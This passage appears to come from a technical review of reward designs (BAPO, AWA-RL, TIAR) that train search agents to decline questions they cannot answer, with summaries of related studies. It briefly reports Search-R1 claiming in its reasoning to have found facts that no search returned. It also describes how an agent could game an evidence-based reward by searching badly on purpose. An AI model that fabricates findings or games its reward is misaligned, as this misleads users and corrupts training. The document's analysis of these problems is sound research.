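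The other two model sizes gave similar results. With the 3B model, precision rose from 45.1% to 52.9%, and accuracy was almost unchanged (45.1% to 44.8%). With the 14B model, precision rose from 56.6% to 65.7%, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 54.0%.

The BAPO agents also mostly declined the right questions. Even with five tries, the plain GRPO agents failed about three-quarters of the questions that the BAPO agents declined (74.7% for the 3B model and 76.7% for both larger ones). By comparison, the plain 7B agent failed about 49% of all test questions with one try, and would have failed fewer with five.

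Precision also improved when Liu and colleagues graded by exact match, but those results imply that the 7B agent declined 19% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 13% in the main results. The grading method shouldn't affect how often the agent declines, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs or from different ways of detecting a decline.

The same idea worked much less well without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues sampled eight attempts per question from the untrained 7B model, kept the correct ones, and kept a decline only if none was correct. They then trained the model to imitate the attempts they had kept. On HotpotQA, it reached a precision of 68.0% but an accuracy of only 24.5%, so it declined about 64% of the questions. The examples reflected which questions the model couldn't answer before training, and imitating them gave it no way to get better at searching.

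### Which of BAPO's rules matter

Liu and colleagues tested variations on the 3B model, averaging the results over the four question sets.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Decline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 45.1% | 45.1% | 0% |
| Full BAPO | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |
| No suspension for varied answers | 43.3% | 52.0% | 20.4% |
| No suspension of either kind | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| No early bonus at all | 40.7% | 40.7% | 0% |
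| Early bonus whenever declines are below 20% | 39.2% | 53.9% | 30.2% |
| Early bonus whenever declines are below 30% | 41.4% | 53.8% | 25.2% |
| No extra sampling | 43.4% | 50.9% | 15.4% |

Suspending the bonus early in training made the biggest difference, but suspending it completely was a mistake. With no early bonus, the agent stopped declining during the first stage, so there were no declines to reinforce once the bonus applied. This complicates the advice to teach an agent to search before rewarding declines, because the agent also has to keep declining occasionally in the meantime. The 5% floor is a simple way to ensure that it does.

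The same row gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. An agent that never declines never receives the bonus, so apart from the extra sampling, it trained the same way as the plain GRPO agent. But its accuracy was 4.4 points lower. If variation between runs accounts for most of that gap, the table doesn't show that the rule about varied answers or the extra sampling helps, since removing either changed accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

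### How AWA-RL prices each question

AWA-RL starts with an agent that has had no reward for declining. Zhang and colleagues run it on the training questions and record its success rate *p* on each one, replacing anything below 0.05 with 0.05. In training, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and a decline scores

decline reward = 1 − *p*^γ

The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues call it the "courage" factor. A smaller γ makes the decline reward smaller on every question:

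| Success rate *p* | Decline reward, γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The program then corrects these rewards according to how often the agent is declining. It takes the average of 1 − *p*^γ over the questions in a batch as the expected decline rate *e*, and compares it with the actual rate *d*. If *R* is the uncorrected reward, the corrected one is

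*R* − (*R* + 1) × (*d* − *e*) / (1 − *e*) if the agent declines more than expected

*R* + (1 − *R*) × (*e* − *d*) / *e* if it declines less

For a question with *p* = 0.3 at γ = 0.2, *R* is 0.21. Assuming an expected decline rate of 25%, the reward falls to about −0.03, slightly below the score for a wrong answer, if the agent declines 40% of the time. If it declines 12.5% of the time, the reward rises to about 0.61. To keep the rewards from fluctuating sharply, the program smooths the deviation over several steps and rounds it before applying the correction.

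This correction probably protects the agent from collapsing into declining every question. Without a warm start, a fixed decline reward of 0.05 caused that collapse in Zhang and colleagues' agent. AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 can offer nine times as much on the hardest questions without the same result, so the size of the reward can't be the safeguard. With the correction, an expected decline rate of 25% would make every decline reward negative by the time half of the attempts were declines. Zhang and colleagues didn't report a run without the correction, so its protective effect remains an inference.

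The correction can also make the agent decline questions it should answer, because the expected decline rate isn't the best decline rate. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and γ is 1. The uncorrected reward for declining is 0.4, so the agent should answer everything. But the expected decline rate is 40%, and if the agent never declines, the corrected reward for declining rises to 1. Answering and declining become equally good only when that reward falls to 0.6, which happens when the agent declines about 27% of questions, all of which it should answer.

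### The sweep over γ

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at several values of γ, with and without the warm start. The results are averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The rows for γ = 0 show the runs with no decline reward.

| Warm start | γ | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| No | 0.125 | 48.7% | 40.9% | 10.4% | 53.7% |
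| No | 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| No | 0.5 | 38.1% | 22.4% | 39.5% | 60.5% |
| No | 1 | 32.2% | 31.8% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| Yes | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Yes | 0.125 | 54.5% | 33.0% | 12.5% | 62.8% |
| Yes | 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| Yes | 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% | 69.9% |
| Yes | 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

With a warm start, adjusting γ can trade some accuracy for higher precision. At 0.2, the setting Zhang and colleagues prefer, precision rose from 0.559 to 0.662 and accuracy fell from 0.552 to 0.529. For every 100 questions, the agent made nearly 16 fewer errors and gave about two fewer correct answers.

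Without a warm start, the agent trained with a decline reward of γ = 1 gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than the agent trained at γ = 0.2. Large rewards for declining probably interfered with learning to search.

The fairest test of adjusting the reward is to compare it with fixed rewards using the same warm start. A fixed reward of 0.20 gave 48.8% correct answers and 27.3% wrong ones, so AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 gained four correct answers per 100 questions with almost the same number of errors. The advantage is less clear at stricter settings. At γ = 1, the agent gave two more correct answers per 100 than with a fixed reward of 0.60, but also about two more wrong ones, so which is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

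The averages don't show that the agent declined more often on an easier dataset than on a harder one. At γ = 0.2 with a warm start, it declined 34.1% of questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 13.7% in MuSiQue, which is much harder for it. Its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 59.1% to 50.8%, while its accuracy on the other two datasets rose slightly. It still answered 46.8% of all MuSiQue questions wrongly.

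The reward for declining was larger on harder questions, so the formula alone doesn't explain this. The warm start may have contributed. The agent trained without a warm start declined 38.7% of MuSiQue questions and 16.3% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, which is the expected order. A designer who uses both the formula and a warm start should compare decline rates across question sources rather than rely on the average.

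Zhang and colleagues also warn that a reward based on past success will encourage language models to decline more questions about minority cultures and other under-represented subjects, because models tend to know less about them. Those declines may be honest, but people who ask about such subjects would get fewer answers.

### The thresholds these rewards imply

For AWA-RL, suppose the agent's chance of being right is still the *p* measured before training. Answering earns *p* on average and declining earns 1 − *p*^γ, so the break-even point is where

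*p* + *p*^γ = 1

At γ = 1 this gives *p* = 0.5. At γ = 0.2 the solution is about 0.245, since 0.245^0.2 is 0.755. The other settings fall in between or below:

| γ | Answer threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.125 | 19% |

A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected reward for answering is *p*, which gives the 25% threshold at γ = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues instead explain their reward by treating *p*^γ as the expected reward for answering and comparing it with 1 − *p*^γ. That comparison would favour answering whenever *p* is above about 3%.

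The thresholds leave out several things. The agent improves during training, so its real chance of answering a question correctly drifts away from the estimate. The batch correction moves every reward up or down. Zhang and colleagues also reward attempts for citing passages that support the answer, and give this more weight than the outcome.

Even so, the warm-started results fit the thresholds well. Between γ = 0 and 0.2, the agent's accuracy fell by 2.3 points while its decline rate rose by 18.0 points, so it would have correctly answered about 13% of the questions it newly declined. Between 0.2 and 1, the share was 37%. If each stricter agent declines every question the milder one did, as well as others, the first share should lie between 0% and 25% and the second between 25% and 50%, and both do.

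BAPO's threshold for declining depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose the other seven all try to answer, each with the same independent chance *p* of being right. A decline earns 0.5 only if all seven fail, so its expected reward is 0.5 × (1 − *p*)^7. The expected reward for answering is *p*, ignoring partial credit. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.15, since 0.5 × 0.85^7 is about 0.16.

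The threshold therefore depends on the number of attempts per question, which a designer might choose only to save computation. It would be about 10% with 16 attempts and about 20% with five. It also rises when the agent declines in more of the attempts, because that leaves fewer in which it could find the answer, which would cancel the bonus.

GRPO changes these figures again, because the size of a decline reward cancels out in groups with no correct answer, as Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove in *EchoSpec*. BAPO gives its bonus only in such groups, so, format errors aside, a bonus of 0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.05 or 5. The next table shows the chance of being right below which declining becomes more common, assuming eight attempts and no suspension of the bonus.

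| Attempts that decline | Threshold from average reward | Threshold from GRPO's advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 15% | 22% |
| 4 of 8 | 20% | 25% |
| 7 of 8 | 33% | 50% |

Leaving out the division brings training back to the thresholds in the middle column. Yang and colleagues did this with a different reward, which subtracts a penalty for a wrong answer and gives 0 for declining an answerable question. With the division and a penalty of only 0.1, their agent declined 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Without the division, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.2 increased the decline rate from 31.3% to 44.9% on questions whose supporting passages they had removed.

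### Where errors are costly

Thresholds of 15% to 25% suit uses where a wrong answer does little harm. The invented trivia service from the earlier examples had a threshold of 20%, so either method would suit it reasonably well. The medical assistant's threshold was 93%, far above what either method produces.

Suppose a BAPO agent is right half the time on a medical question. If it declines in one of its eight attempts, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one of the other seven is correct, and then the decline earns nothing. Training therefore teaches the agent to answer, even though half of its answers are wrong. A larger bonus wouldn't help, because declines would still almost never earn it.

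With the medical assistant's error penalty of 19 and decline reward of −0.4, and ignoring search penalties, BAPO's 361 correct answers, 260 errors and 104 declines add up to about −4,620. This is clearly better than the plain GRPO agent, which would score about −6,375, but an agent that declined all 725 questions would score −290. The strictest warm-started AWA-RL agent would also do worse than declining everything.

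AWA-RL could reach a higher threshold with γ above 1, but Zhang and colleagues don't allow values that high. A threshold of 90% would need a γ of about 22. At that setting, a question the agent gets right half the time would have a decline reward of almost exactly 1, so the method would behave much like a very high fixed reward.

Adding an error penalty is the more direct solution. If a wrong answer lost 9 points under BAPO's rule, the threshold would be about 90%, because the bonus almost never applies at that level and the threshold would depend almost entirely on the penalty. The penalty would also make declining attractive on nearly every question early in training. A designer would probably have to introduce it gradually, after the agent had learned to search. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this.

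### TIAR and two related rewards

TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, adjusts for difficulty by changing the advantage of declining, not the reward scores. It begins with the ternary reward and calculates GRPO's advantages as usual. It then adds λ(1 − 2*p̂*) to the advantage of each decline, where *p̂* is the share of the group's answers that are correct, excluding declines, and λ is normally 1. If two attempts are correct, four are wrong and two decline, *p̂* is one-third and each decline's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63. If four are correct, two are wrong and two decline, it falls from −0.30 to −0.63. The method therefore keeps the ternary reward's 50% threshold but encourages declining more strongly below it and discourages declining more strongly above it.

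Pan and colleagues apply the adjustment after GRPO's normalization because a higher decline reward raises the group's average, which weakens the training signal for correct answers on hard questions. When they put the same formula into the reward itself, accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%, but such a small difference between single runs is weak evidence.

TIAR was not tested with search, and retrieval was left to future work. Training used only 656 questions, and all the test questions were single-turn. On a score for how well a model chooses when to decline, TIAR beat the ternary reward on just 17 of 31 test sets. The reported averages on that score are also hard to reconcile, because the ternary reward averages 72.45 in one comparison, while TIAR's 71.9 is described elsewhere as the highest.

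*REIN* (2026) uses a harsher version of the group rule. A decline scores +1 when the group's attempts indicate that the model can't solve the question, and −1 when they indicate that it can. BAPO would score a decline on a solvable question 0, the same as a wrong answer, so its agent has less reason to avoid declining such questions.

For search agents, the decline reward can also depend on the quality of what the agent retrieved. *Trust Within?* divides cases into four types, by whether the model's own knowledge is reliable and whether the retrieved passages are good, and sets a reward for each. BAPO and AWA-RL use only success rates, so neither distinguishes an attempt whose searches went well from one whose searches found nothing.

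### Cost, settings and evidence

| | BAPO | AWA-RL | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Up to 16 more attempts on unsolved questions | A run over the training questions beforehand | Almost none |
| Main settings | Early decline floor, number of extra samples, limit on varied answers, group size | γ, lower limits on *p* and the expected decline rate, smoothing | λ |
| Trained with search | Yes | Yes | No |
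| Models | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B |

AWA-RL's preliminary run takes considerable computation, because each attempt may involve several searches. If it took 16 attempts at each of 5,000 questions, it would add 80,000 attempts to the 400,000 in training. The run gives the designer a single setting that changes the decline rate predictably, at least with a warm start. BAPO needs no advance estimate and adds attempts only for questions where the first eight produced nothing to reward. But its settings are harder to relate to a threshold, and the published tests of them are too noisy to guide fine adjustments.

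The evidence for BAPO and AWA-RL is encouraging, but it comes only from small models searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Liu and colleagues note that such a collection lacks the noise and constant change of the web. BAPO's agents had only three searches, so when no attempt succeeded, the search limit was partly responsible. With ten searches, the same agent might solve some of the questions it had learned to decline.

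An outside test of AWA-RL is less encouraging. Yang and colleagues ran the model that Zhang and colleagues had released on 507 questions after removing the passages that supplied the answers. The model never declined. It answered wrongly in 26.8% of attempts, hit a length limit in 13.6%, and asked for a fifth search in the other 59.6%, when only four were allowed. On ordinary question sets, it declined only 0.2–1.1% of the time.

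These figures don't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues' own results. They had allowed their agent 20 turns, and with fewer it may not have reached the point of declining. They had also taught it to write "not enough information", which isn't among Yang and colleagues' examples of the wording their program detects, so the program may have missed some of its declines, although Yang and colleagues did audit the attempts on the altered questions. Still, an agent that declines only when it has plenty of searches left is of limited use, and a designer should test any trained agent under the search limit it will have in practice.

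BAPO's scores and AWA-RL's can't be compared directly, even though both papers report results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three of the same question sets. Liu and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, while Zhang and colleagues trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The agents had different search limits, different language models judged their answers, and the best AWA-RL results depend on a warm start that BAPO didn't use. Even with no decline reward, agents answered 29.5% of MuSiQue questions correctly in Liu and colleagues' test and 39.2% in Zhang and colleagues' after the warm start. The papers also combine accuracy and precision differently in their overall scores.

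Comparing each method with its own baseline is safer, but it doesn't show which method is better. Without a warm start, AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 avoided 19.5 errors per 100 questions and lost 3.4 correct answers, while BAPO avoided 13.1 errors and lost 1.2. BAPO lost fewer correct answers for each error avoided, but that may be because it declined less. The first questions an agent learns to decline are usually the ones it was least likely to get right.

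## Preventing invented answers after a failed search

BAPO and AWA-RL base the reward for declining on how often the agent solves a question, not on what it found in the current attempt. If the agent fails on a question it usually solves, for instance because it wrote a poor query, both methods can reward guessing more than declining.

### The gap in per-question rewards

If an agent solves a question 80% of the time, declining it under AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 earns 1 − 0.8^0.2, or about 0.04. If the search finds nothing useful on one attempt and the agent's best guess has a 15% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.15 on average. Guessing therefore earns more than declining, although 85% of such guesses will be wrong.

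BAPO withholds its bonus for declining if any other attempt in the group succeeded. If seven other attempts at a question each have an 80% chance of success, all seven fail in about one group in 78,000, so an honest decline on that question almost never receives the bonus.

GRPO's advantages also favor guessing over declining. Suppose 13 of the other 15 attempts are correct and two are wrong. A decline with a reward of 0.04 gets an advantage of −2.01. A guess gets +0.38 if it is right and −2.08 if it is wrong, which averages −1.71, so training discourages both but discourages declining more.

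All these figures are inferred from the formulas, not measured in experiments. AWA-RL's batch correction would change them, and could raise the decline reward above 0.15 if the agent had been declining much less than expected. But it would raise that reward just as much for an attempt that had already found the answer. The gap probably matters most on questions the agent can recognise as easy. If the agent can't tell easy questions from hard ones, it learns from the average reward after a failed search, and most failed searches come from hard questions, where AWA-RL gives a larger reward for declining.

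### Four kinds of failure

The right response depends on what the search returned.

| Result of the search | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or a message that nothing was found | Rephrase the query while another search is worth its cost, then decline unless a memory answer is above the answer threshold |
| Irrelevant passages | The same as for an empty result |
| Misleading passages, which seem to support a wrong answer | Check that a passage supports each step, search for any missing step, and decline if it stays missing |
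| A statement that the answer is unknown | Check that the statement fits the question, then decline and give the reason |

An agent should behave the same way in the first two cases, but they look very different to it. A search tool normally returns its best matches even when its collection doesn't contain the answer, so a failed search looks like a successful one until the agent reads the passages.

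Misleading passages are harder to handle. Zhang and colleagues show an AWA-RL agent trying to answer what happened to the Curonians who lived where the racing-team founder Erich Zakowski was born. The first search placed his birth in East Prussia. The second returned several accurate passages about a different group of Curonians, a Baltic people who had merged with neighbouring tribes by the 16th century. The agent drafted that as its answer, but noticed that it still needed a source connecting the Curonians with East Prussia. A page on East Prussia gave the correct answer, that the Soviet Union had expelled those who stayed behind after the war.

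### Telling the agent that a search failed

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what agents do when a search tool reports a failure instead of returning irrelevant passages. They gave seven agents, unmodified from their released versions, a keyword index of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

Each question was run twice, once with the full index and once with the answer removed. For the second run, a filter deleted every passage from the articles that supplied the answer, about 30 passages per question, and any other passage that contained an accepted answer. The search tool filled the gaps with the next-best matches, so the agents couldn't detect the deletion from a shorter list of results. A scan of all 266,969 passages that the agents saw in the runs with the answer removed found none that contained it, so any correct answer in those runs came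 from memory.

Only 257 of the 2,837 questions from Natural Questions and 783 of the 5,918 from HotpotQA met all the conditions of this control. The study used 300 of those 783.

When the answer was missing, the tool gave one of five responses:

- a bare code meaning "no result";
- an empty list;
- the code with an *explanation* that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information;
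- the explanation with a *suggestion* to try another query or answer "unknown";
- the usual irrelevant passages, with a warning that they might be irrelevant.

For comparison, some runs kept the ordinary tool but added a prompt instruction to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the results held no evidence. The table gives the decline rates on questions with the answer removed, averaged over the two question sets.

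| | Ordinary tool | Added instruction | Tool explains | Tool explains and suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 18.6% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 42.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.2% | 36.1% | 57.3% | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.6% | 14.0% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 20.7% | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | – | 0.8% | 4.6% |

(The seventh agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran in fewer conditions. On Natural Questions, the explanation raised its decline rate only from 4.7% to 7.4%.)

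For the first three agents, the explanation cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The decline rate was 83.7% with the explanation and 92.5% with the suggestion. The bare code and the empty list worked nearly as well as the explanation, with decline rates of 79.5% and 79.4%. The warning barely helped, with a decline rate of 29.2% compared with 24.4% for the ordinary tool. It still showed the agent the irrelevant passages, and 65% of the wrong answers given with the ordinary tool copied words from such a passage.

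When the tool explained the failure, Search-R1 declined under 1% of the time and searched more, with its average rising from 2.9 to 4.6 searches on Natural Questions and from 3.5 to 5.2 on HotpotQA. In 72% of the attempts that then ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. In one attempt, it wrote that it had found out who Laertes's father was, although the tool had refused four searches and returned no passages.

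Search-R1 rarely declined to answer, and Chandradevan and colleagues point to its training reward, which never gave credit for "unknown". Search-R1's prompt may also have contributed, because it had no option to decline, while the other agents' prompt included an instruction to write "unknown" if they couldn't answer. But the suggestion in the tool's response did include that option, and Search-R1 used it less than 5% of the time.

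Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. When the tool explained its failure, they answered 39% of the questions correctly and 43% incorrectly, and most of the remaining attempts ended without a final answer. About 47% of their answers were therefore correct, though the real figure may be higher because the scoring required a text match. That accuracy would justify answering for the hypothetical trivia service, which has a threshold of 20%, but for the medical assistant, which has a threshold of 93%, they should have declined unless they could identify the few answers they were nearly sure of.

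The added instruction made Opus 5.5 decline about a fifth of the questions, mostly ones it would otherwise have answered correctly. Its correct answers fell by about 16 points and its wrong answers by only 4. A likely reason is that the correct answers had no supporting passage, so the instruction ruled them out, while many of the wrong answers rested on a passage that the agent treated as evidence.

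The refusals in these tests were always accurate because the program had a record of which answers it had removed. A real tool has to detect its own failures. A simple detector, which used only the search scores, was set to refuse wrongly on about 5% of answerable questions. With Qwen3-8B, it refused at least once on 16% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 37% of those from HotpotQA, and the agent's decline rate rose only to about 26% on each. A language model used as the judge refused on 61% and 71% of these unanswerable questions, respectively, but it also refused on roughly 30% of answerable ones.

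A designer can make the search tool give accurate refusals during training in the same way, but an agent may then learn to depend on them. If the deployed tool returns irrelevant passages instead, the agent must recognise those too, so training should include both refusals and irrelevant passages.

### Misleading and negative evidence

Removing the passages makes a question unanswerable from the index, but some questions have no answer anywhere. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about future events, some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some lack necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). For the last kind, asking for the missing context, such as which Georgia the user means, also counts as declining.

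They tested nine models with and without search. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct declining on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (They report these as changes of 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the starting values.)

One small model accounts for much of the fall. Hermes3-3B went from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight went from 52.7% to 50.2% on average. Search did reduce declining in most of them, but by much less than the headline figure suggests. (The published figures for the nine models also average 53.6% without search, a point below the stated 54.7%.)

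When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy jumped with the first search and levelled off after about seven, but its rate of correct declining kept falling. An agent that keeps searching for an answer that doesn't exist has more chances to find something that looks like one.

A language model then sorted the retrieved documents into misleading ones, which seemed to support an answer, and negative ones, which indicated that the question had no answer. Two columns in the published results appear to be swapped, because the figures given as shares of questions add up to far more than 100%. With the columns switched back, six models correctly declined 16–20% of the questions for which they retrieved only misleading documents, and 89–99% of those for which they retrieved only negative ones. The printed rates are 0% and 100%.

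Either version shows a strong association, but the questions weren't assigned to these groups at random. Questions whose searches return only negative documents may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added ten negative documents per question to the collection, correct declining rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The added documents may have ranked too low for the agents to see them, so this increase probably understates the effect of reading one. Negative documents are also rare in practice, making up 13–22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions.

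Prompts that permit declining had a larger effect. An instruction to consider declining raised the rate from 50.2% to 60.2%, first asking the model whether the question was answerable raised it to 61.5%, and examples of suitable declines raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in each case. Designers should therefore compare a new reward against such a prompt before crediting the reward with any improvement.

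In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) found that models declined less often when given passages closer to the answer, even if the passages didn't contain it. The researchers supplied the passages directly, without a search tool. Gemma-4-31B declined 57.8% of the time when the passages were on topic but came from documents that weren't evidence for the answer, and 42.6% when they came from evidence documents but lacked the answer. The rate fell from 41.8% to 27.9% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 31.9% to 21.2% for gpt-oss-120b, while Nemotron-3-Nano almost never declined with either kind of passage. Some of the extra answers may have been sound inferences from partial evidence.

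A model can also become less likely to decline when it has already given an answer in the conversation. Gemma declined 383 questions when given on-topic passages that lacked the answer. When Pagadala and colleagues repeated those questions with the model's own earlier wrong answer stated confidently in the conversation, it declined only 190 of them and repeated the wrong answer on 160. An agent that writes down a guess before its first search may likewise repeat that guess instead of declining, though they didn't test this.

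### Stopping after useless results

An agent may recognise that a passage is irrelevant but not act on that judgement. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that could fail by returning paragraphs from other questions. They asked each agent, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether its latest result was useful. The agents called the failed results useless 97–100% of the time.

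After five results in a row that they judged useless, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Otherwise, they usually kept searching until they had used all eight permitted actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had five such results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the program forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Adding information to the prompt didn't reliably fix this. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues told the smaller models how many actions they had, the models tended to answer on the last one. Doubling the limit moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth but didn't increase the number of successes. When the search tool kept failing, Search-R1 searched until it reached its limit on 45% of questions, even though it had been trained with a search tool.

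A simple rule outside the model worked better. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the program allowed it only to finish. Haiku's average success over six patterns of failure and recovery rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, and Search-R1's from 40.3% to 42.7%. The limit of five suited a tool that either recovered after at most three failures or never recovered, so a different tool would need a different limit.

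The study counted correct answers, including those from memory, and didn't measure declining. A forced stop could equally let the agent choose between answering and declining. Haiku's forced answers were right 40% of the time, so with a threshold of 50% it should have declined most of these questions.

The reward also needs a score for attempts that run out of searches without answering or declining. In 19 of 51 attempts by Pagadala and colleagues' Nemotron agent, the decisive passage was in the agent's input from the start, but it searched until it reached its limit and then returned nothing. Such an attempt should score less than a decline, because otherwise the agent has no incentive to tell the user that it found no answer.

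### Removing the answer during training

A training program can hide the passages containing the answer on some attempts at a question and reward the agent for declining on those attempts. Because the question's wording stays the same, the agent has to use the search results to decide whether to decline.

Suppose the program removes the passages on 20% of attempts. Declining earns 1 on those attempts and 0 on the rest, and a correct answer always earns 1. On the findable question from the earlier examples, a search succeeds 60% of the time if the passages are there. Out of 100 attempts, 20 searches fail because the program removed the passages and 32 fail for other reasons. The program therefore caused 20 of these 52 failures, or 38%, so after a failed search, declining earns 0.38 on average and a guess earns 0.15.

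Declining without searching earns 0.20, because the agent has no sign yet that anything is missing. Searching first, then answering if the search succeeds and declining if it fails, earns 0.63. This scheme discourages premature declining more strongly than a fixed decline reward, which would give the agent 0.38 whether or not it had searched.

It also closes the gap on easy questions, such as the earlier one that the agent solves 80% of the time. If an answer is 90% likely to be right with good evidence and 15% likely to be right as a guess, searches must succeed about 87% of the time. Failed searches are then rare enough that, when one occurs, there is a 65% chance the program removed the answer. Declining therefore earns 0.65, compared with the 0.04 that AWA-RL would give.

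These calculations identify the best policy, but training may not reach it. In the closest results described so far, from Zhang and colleagues, training with a large share of unanswerable questions led the agent without a warm start to decline many ordinary questions too. Those unanswerable questions were separate additions, so the results don't show how an agent would respond to a familiar question with its passages removed. They do suggest starting with a small share of such questions and watching the decline rate on questions that still have their passages.

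GRPO creates a further problem if every attempt in a group has the passages removed, because an agent that declines immediately gets the same credit as one that searches first. Giving credit only for declines that follow at least one search would prevent this, but the agent would waste some searches on questions that are plainly unanswerable.

The filter has to remove every passage that contains an accepted answer, not only the main articles. In Chandradevan and colleagues' tests, even after the main articles were deleted, the filter had to remove some other passage with an accepted answer on 27% of searches. Without that second step, the program would sometimes reward the agent for declining when the answer was in the search results.

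### Tying the decline reward to the evidence

The program can also leave the index unchanged and check the passages each attempt retrieved. It has the correct answer during training, so it can search the passages for that answer or use a language model to judge whether they support it. It rewards declining only if the answer wasn't in the passages.

With a decline reward of 0.5, the agent that had an unlucky search on the easy question earns more by declining than by guessing, which earns 0.15. In the GRPO group described above, the advantage of declining rises from −2.01 to −1.01, while that of guessing stays at −1.71. Both remain worse than an attempt that finds the answer.

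The agent could earn this reward by deliberately searching badly. On the findable question, a useless query followed by a decline earns 0.5, while a proper search earns 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so a competent agent has no reason to fail on purpose. An untrained agent that rarely finds anything does have a reason, so this reward needs the same precautions against collapse as a fixed reward.

The check can also be wrong. A passage may contain the word "Italy" but no information about where a director was born. If the agent reads that passage and declines to answer, a simple text match would wrongly mark the decline as premature. A language model can judge whether the passage supports the answer, but it takes more compute and also makes mistakes.

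Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, tested a similar idea on models that received three retrieved passages and couldn't search for more. They sampled answers without any passages to find out whether the model knew the answer, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the passages contained or implied it. They then built 10,000 preference pairs and trained the models on them with DPO:

| Model's memory | Passages | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
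|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | Contain it | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Knows the answer | Lack it | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers |
| Doesn't know it | Contain it | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers |
| Doesn't know it | Lack it | "I don't know" | Wrong answers; the correct answer |

Three Llama models answered correctly or properly declined in 64.1–65.5% of responses. They scored 59.9–64.7% on a measure that combines the share of unanswerable questions they declined with the share of their declines that were justified. Models trained with RAAT and Ret-Robust, two earlier methods for handling irrelevant passages, never declined.

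This is reasonable evidence that a model can learn to decline based on both its memory and the passages it is given. But the passages were fixed, so the models could not search badly on purpose or decide whether to search again.

A system can also assess its evidence without training. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) describes a system that labels each document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant and keeps the irrelevant ones as a record of what did not help. It declines to answer if important parts of the question still lack support when it reaches its search limit. A reward could use these labels for its evidence check, provided the designer first tests them against human judgments.

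### Checking citations

A third remedy is to make the agent cite the passages that support its answer and have a judge check them. Zhang and colleagues did this when training AWA-RL. Their judge received a list of the facts needed to answer each question and counted how many the cited passages contained. It also graded how many citations were repetitive or irrelevant, so the agent couldn't succeed by citing everything.

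The program standardised each score within the group and combined them into a single advantage:

advantage = 2 × outcome + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

The outcome here is the reward for a correct answer, a wrong answer or a decline. Coverage has the largest weight, so two attempts that both answer correctly can receive quite different advantages. One that guessed correctly and cited nothing would receive a lower advantage than one that found both links in the chain.

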